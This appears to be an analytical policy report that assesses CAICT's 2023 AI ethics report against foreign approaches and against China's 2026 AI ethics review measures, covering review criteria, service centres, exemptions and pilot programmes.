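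These subjects were familiar in China at the time. The government's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), the Global AI Governance Initiative, which CAICT cites, calls for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime. China had also joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments expressed particular concern about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology and about problems of control. Another CAICT publication from the same month, *全球数字治理白皮书* (2023), describes AI as having both civilian and military uses and dangers that are hard to predict.

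The most likely explanation is that an ethics team wrote this report and CAICT covers AI safety in separate publications, such as *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024). But a committee that used the seven risks as its checklist could examine a model for biology research thoroughly for bias and privacy without asking whether it might help someone make a weapon.

### Principles, tiers and tests abroad

CAICT begins its survey of other countries with international agreements. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful and just societies. The World Health Organization had published guidance on AI in health, with six principles, in June 2021.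 CAICT reports these numbers but says little about what governments did with the texts, although China's own experience after 2019 showed that principles are easier to agree on than to put into practice.

CAICT's account of individual countries is more useful, because they chose different instruments:

- **The United States** relied on executive policy and voluntary action. President Biden's order of October 2023 set goals for safety, rights and privacy and assigned work to federal departments. Before that came a "blueprint" of five principles for automated systems, a risk management framework from the national standards institute, and voluntary commitments by 15 companies.
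- **The European Union** was turning principles into law. An expert group's guidelines of 2019 set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In December 2023 the EU institutions provisionally agreed on the AI Act, which sorts systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, with matching duties, and adds requirements for general-purpose AI.
- **Germany** had a five-level scheme for algorithms, proposed by its Data Ethics Commission. The lowest level needs no special measures. Higher ones bring official review, extra conditions for approval and continuous supervision, and the highest means a complete ban.
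- **Singapore** published a testing toolkit in May 2022, which CAICT calls the first official one in the world. It combines technical tests with checks of a company's procedures and produces a report for developers, managers and business partners. A foundation set up in June 2023 develops it as open-source software.

Germany also had 20 ethical rules for automated driving. If an accident is unavoidable, the car may not choose between people by age, sex, race, physical condition or similar features, and programmers cannot settle true dilemmas in advance with a standard formula. This directly addresses the trolley problem, though CAICT does not refer back to its own discussion of it. The rules forbid choosing by personal features but do not say what the car should do instead.

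Singapore's approach comes closest to what Chinese committees lacked, because a test could show how much accuracy differs between groups of patients, though not how large a difference is fair.

### Was the American and European contrast fair?

CAICT describes the American model as oriented towards markets and innovation, and the European one as active intervention. It adds that the United States still lacked binding law specific to AI. That was largely right at the federal level, where Congress had passed no general AI statute and companies could ignore the blueprint and the risk framework without penalty.

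However, besides stating goals, the order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, a requirement CAICT leaves out. CAICT's Cruise case also shows how much American regulation came from authorities that do not specialise in AI. As Koopman explains, Cruise needed permission from one Californian agency to operate without a safety driver and from another to charge for rides, and regulators suspended its operations after the accident. Federal rules required it to report crashes, and its false report led to a criminal charge.

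The EU's AI Act was only a provisional agreement when CAICT published its report, so no company yet had to comply with it. The American system CAICT compared it with was already in operation. The comparison captured the direction each was taking on general AI legislation, but it was a poor guide to how strictly either controlled a particular product in December 2023. A Chinese carmaker, for example, would have been wrong to take "market-oriented" to mean lightly regulated.

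President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

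## The report's proposals and the AI ethics review rules of 2026

CAICT ends its report with four proposals for China. The first is to balance innovation with ethics by supporting basic technology such as chips and algorithms, developing AI products that guard against AI's risks, and keeping companies and government in close contact so that rules can change quickly. The second is to improve governance by involving many disciplines and parties, sorting AI uses into tiers, and turning ethical principles into software tools and technical standards. The third is to provide better training for the people who build AI and for the public. The fourth is to cooperate internationally through the United Nations, regional bodies, and exchanges between companies and scholars.

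Under the report's more specific proposals, AI students would take ethics courses, and students of ethics and law would get an introduction to AI. Companies would train new staff and repeat the training regularly, especially for product developers, and would share their tools with suppliers and smaller firms. Engineers would build software that checks products for bias, privacy leaks and unexplainable decisions. Novels, films and short videos would introduce AI ethics to the general public.

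CAICT asks regulators to improve the review rules and make ethical norms predictable, but it does not design its own review procedure or discuss who should review a project, how reviewers should vote or what an applicant has to prove. This is understandable, since the 2023 Measures already had a procedure. Committees lacked a way to judge algorithms, so CAICT's proposal for technical standards was useful, although it included no measure of fairness and no threshold.

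### Four tiers and three tracks

CAICT would assign an AI use to a tier by the size of its ethical risk and how far the effects reach. The 2023 Measures have three tracks for projects that need a review, and they correspond only roughly to the tiers:

| CAICT's tier | What CAICT proposes | Nearest equivalent in the 2023 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no ethical impact | Simpler procedures and encouragement to innovate | No review, or a simplified review by two members |
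| Some ethical impact | Ethical requirements, a risk assessment and clear responsibility | Ordinary review by a committee |
| High risk, with long-term and broad impact | Stricter supervision by several means | Committee review plus expert re-examination |
| Unacceptable impact | Consider banning deployment | None |

CAICT's tiers apply to uses of AI, whereas the tracks apply to research and development projects. A hospital's use of finished diagnostic software it has bought would fall under one of CAICT's tiers, but under the 2023 Measures the hospital needs a review only if its own work with the software counts as a scientific or technological activity.

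The third tier is also hard to apply. CAICT reserves it for fields where AI has long-term and broad effects. The autonomous dosing system for intensive care could kill a patient without broadly affecting society, yet it belongs on the re-examination list.

The fourth tier has no counterpart. A committee can refuse an individual project, and Chinese law forbids research that violates science and technology ethics, but the 2023 Measures contain no general list of banned uses that a company could check before it starts work. CAICT's proposal only recommends that China "consider" bans and gives no example of a use that would deserve one, so a regulator using it to fill this gap would still have had the difficult task of deciding which uses to ban.

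### Local guidance and the 2025 draft

Chongqing supplemented the 2023 Measures with local guidance in December 2024. Beijing's science and technology commission also drafted implementing rules, *关于加强科技伦理治理的实施办法（征求意见稿）*, sometime after July 2024. The draft opens by repeating the national principles and promises a system that fits both local conditions and international practice.

In August 2025, MIIT published a draft of national AI rules for comment, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). MIIT and nine other bodies issued the final text, the 2026 AI Measures. According to gmt8press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*, the notice is dated 20 March 2026 but came out on 2 April. The rules took effect on the day of issue, so they formally applied for almost two weeks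 before companies could read the final version. The ten issuers include the Cyberspace Administration, which did not help issue the 2023 Measures.

The 2026 AI Measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, and they add human dignity to the areas of concern named in the 2023 Measures. The 2023 Measures apply to anything the AI Measures don't address (Article 35), so the basic procedure remains, with some additions. An applicant has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are sufficient, the reviewers have seven working days to issue a new decision (Article 16). Organisations that work together on a project can recognise each other's reviews (Article 18).

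Several changes between the draft and the final text affect what reviewers will look for:

- The draft had five review criteria and none specifically for privacy. The final text has six, including one for privacy.
- Respect for intellectual property was among the draft's principles but is missing from the final ones, although copyright was one of CAICT's main concerns about generated content.
- Under the draft, applicants had to assess the risks of intended use, misuse and abuse. The final text mentions only the risks of the "expected application" (Article 12).
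- For penalties, the draft named only the Science and Technology Progress Law. The final text adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information (Article 32).

The change on misuse is a step backwards because applicants no longer have an explicit duty to raise the subject. The developer of a biology model could accurately describe its use in drug research and leave out what a malicious user might do with it, although a careful committee can still ask. The change on penalties partly closes a gap in the 2023 Measures, under which companies that fund their own research faced little risk of penalties in ordinary cases. The data laws can apply to such companies, but probably only when an ethical failure also breaks one of those laws.

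Article 9's requirement to set up an ethics committee keeps the condition about "sensitive" areas from the 2023 Measures, and still does not define those areas. It is therefore narrower than Geopolitechs's account, in which all universities, institutes and companies developing AI must now set up a committee.

### The six review criteria

Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures gives reviewers a list of questions for every AI project:

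1. **Human wellbeing.** Does the project have scientific and social value, and are its risks reasonable in relation to its benefits?
2. **Fairness.** Are the choice of training data and the design of the system reasonable? Has the developer taken steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨)?
3. **Controllability and trustworthiness.** Can the system cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference? Can users guide it and intervene? Are there plans for monitoring and emergencies?
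4. **Transparency and explainability.** Does the developer reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and use effective techniques to make it more explainable?
5. **Traceability.** Do logs record what happened to data, algorithms and models at each stage? Are the staff qualified?
6. **Privacy.** Are the safeguards sufficient whenever the developer collects, stores, processes or uses data?

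This is more helpful than the short list of principles in the 2023 Measures, because a committee can check whether logs exist or whether a user can override the system. But words like "reasonable" and "sufficient" leave the threshold to the reviewers. For example, they now have to ask what the developer did about a gap in accuracy between groups, but must still decide how large a gap is acceptable.

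Guidelines for individual fields may help more. On 27 August 2026 the Ministry of Science and Technology published a guideline on research into AI for medical imaging, written by the medical subcommittee of the national ethics committee. 刘 (2026) reports in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* that developers have to test whether results can be reproduced across devices, hospitals and populations, look for bias during data collection, labelling, training and evaluation, and be cautious about training on synthetic data. Subcommittee member Wang Guoyu stresses the needs of children, older people and patients with rare diseases.

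Such tests would show whether a model works only in the hospital where its developers trained it. According to 刘, the guideline also requires an "appropriate standard" for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), which again leaves others to set the exact levels. Another guideline, on the development of intelligent robots, followed around the beginning of December, according to Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026).

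### Review by an outside centre

The main new institution is the "service centre", which provincial authorities and national ministries can set up at existing organisations to review projects, carry out expert re-examinations, train staff and give advice (Article 11). A company that has no committee, or whose committee is not capable of the review, commissions a centre to do it. Developers without an employer must also use a centre (Article 12). The authorities supervise the centres, which need qualified full-time staff.

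This could ease the problem of organisations reviewing themselves, since the centre's staff do not work for the applicant. Small companies would also no longer have to find seven suitable committee members. But the safeguards against conflicts of interest are incomplete. The new text bars a centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project, which the 2025 draft did not, but nothing in Article 11 stops a centre from advising a company on a project and then reviewing it. The 2023 Measures require committee members with a conflict of interest to withdraw, but the new text only provides that centres "may" follow the committees' rules when they organise a review.

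CAICT wanted to speed up work on its planned service centre in the second half of 2026, according to MLex. The centre is meant both to review projects and to advise companies. It could do both properly if different people handled each task, but the 2026 AI Measures do not require that.

### The re-examination list and the Article 26 exemption

The list of AI projects that need expert re-examination repeats, unchanged, the three AI items of the 2023 Measures, which cover human-machine systems, public opinion and autonomous decisions. The 2025 draft had the same three. MIIT now manages the list together with the Ministry of Science and Technology and can update it (Article 21), but as issued it does not reflect the advances in AI since 2023. For example, the list covers a model that could help someone make a biological weapon only if the model fits one of the three existing descriptions.

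Under Article 26, an AI activity may be exempt from expert re-examination if it is already subject to registration, filing or official approval and the authorities check its compliance with ethics as part of that process. The article mentions the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and its wording allows for others. In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), MIIT's science and technology department says the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies.

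The 2023 Measures left open whether filing an algorithm with the state could replace the expert panel. Under Article 26 it can, but the condition about ethics is ambiguous. The Chinese text joins "condition of approval" and "content of supervision" with a comma used for lists. CSET's translation of the same phrase in the draft has "and", while Geopolitechs has "or". If the comma means "and", a filing scheme would qualify only if ethics were a condition of approval. If it means "or", it would be enough for regulators to supervise ethics in some form, and many chatbots and news feeds could avoid the panel, even though they are the most obvious candidates for the item on public opinion. MIIT's explanation only repeats the wording. In either case, the exemption covers only the expert panel, and the first review remains compulsory.

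Geopolitechs also claims that companies must submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, and that ride-hailing and food delivery platforms must let humans override their algorithms. Neither duty appears in the 37 articles, though other Chinese rules may impose them. Filing comes up only in Article 26, under which it can let a company skip a step. Reviewers must consider "algorithmic exploitation" and user control, but the text does not mention delivery or ride-hailing.

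### Pilots at home and a plan for abroad

In May 2026 MIIT started a pilot programme to apply the rules in some cities first. Xinhua's *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* (2026) reports that it chose provinces that already host national pilot zones for the AI industry. These places are to write more detailed provincial rules, help organisations set up committees, try out service centres and carry out reviews. They should then turn their experience into technical standards. MIIT also planned a national network to monitor ethical risks, training materials and regular "ethics classes".

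The order is sensible, because reviewers who have handled real cases are better placed to write a standard than a ministry that has seen none, though it leaves the first applicants with the least settled rules. On 26 August, officials told a press conference that MIIT was organising review and service work in several cities, according to Beijing News's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). They added that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards. That figure covers AI in general, so it does not show how many would help an ethics committee.

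MIIT also helped launch an International Action Plan on AI Ethics Governance on 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026) lists the plan's main themes as ethics throughout the AI life cycle, risk tiers, agile governance, cooperation along the supply chain and public awareness. The plan is not binding and calls on countries to act according to their own circumstances. MIIT promised to work with developing countries on governance skills and to encourage open-source tools for improving explainability, protecting privacy and correcting bias.

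### Evidence from practice

Officials should be able to count the committees, because organisations still have to register them and report on them every year (Article 30). But the 2026 AI Measures do not require anyone to publish the totals or how often committees refuse a project. The pilot programme includes a mechanism for reporting on reviews, which could eventually produce these figures. CAICT wrote in 2023 that several companies had set up ethics committees, brought in outside experts and published regular reports on their work, but it did not name or count them.

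张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, quotes Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou, who finds that ethics committees vary widely in ability between institutions. Liu wants committees to hire independent advisers when their members do not know a technology, and warns that researchers must follow the approved plan in substance, not just in form. He also insists that recognising another institution's review does not remove the need for review. Liu is describing medicine, where Chinese committees have the most experience, so newer committees in AI companies may well find the work harder.

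Before the AI rules, medical ethics scholars already worried that review was becoming a formality and described committees that stamped funding applications without examining them. In *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (April 2025), the China Center for Information Industry Development, another research institute linked to MIIT, listed unsolved practical problems and unanswered requests from companies among the reasons to improve the system.

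MIIT concedes in its explanation that companies lack technical methods, complete standards and tools for governance. Its response is the chapter on services, which covers support for small firms, training and shared tools. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), thinks the new rules fill gaps in the review of AI but need technical support, such as explainable AI and software that detects deepfakes. Better tools would help a committee that wants to examine a project, but they do little about one that wants to approve its employer's project quickly. The independence of the service centres matters more for that problem.

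### Did CAICT's report influence the rules?

The 2026 texts appear to follow CAICT's proposals closely. The 2026 AI Measures promote technical standards, risk assessment tools, ethics courses, public education and international cooperation (Articles 4 to 8). Article 6 supports using technology to prevent ethical risks, much as CAICT had suggested. The action plan adds tiers and agile governance.

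However, most of these ideas were official policy before CAICT published its report. The 2022 Opinions had already called for agile governance, ethical standards, training, public education, international cooperation and a list of high-risk activities. Agile governance also has its own article in the 2021 ethical norms. The two proposals that go furthest beyond the 2022 Opinions are the tiers and the use of AI against AI risks. Both appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government announced in October 2023 and which CAICT cites. The similarities could therefore come from CAICT and the ministries drawing on the same policy documents.

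The 2026 AI Measures omit CAICT's most distinctive suggestion, a top tier of uses that would be banned. They keep the simplified, ordinary and re-examined tracks, and reviewers choose between the ordinary and simplified procedures according to how likely and serious the risks are.

There is also no direct evidence that CAICT drafted the rules. It is not one of the ten issuing bodies, and MIIT's explanation traces the rules to the 2022 Opinions, the 2023 Measures and a Party decision of July 2024 without mentioning CAICT. Given its close ties to MIIT, CAICT could plausibly have contributed behind the scenes. But in the spring of 2023, months before the report appeared, the ministry had already assigned its ethics bodies to prepare review norms for AI. Even if CAICT staff helped to write the 2026 AI Measures, that would not show that the December report shaped them. The planned service centre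 is better evidence of influence, but on how the rules are carried out rather than on their content.

CAICT's later publications put more weight on safety. It published a report on AI risk governance in 2024 and a study of AI safety (安全, which also means security) governance in January 2026. CAICT had long treated safety separately from ethics, so the new titles alone do not show that its views changed, but they fit a wider shift in the field. The 2025 study by the China Center for Information Industry Development listed loss of control as one of its five types of ethical risk, a category missing from CAICT's seven.
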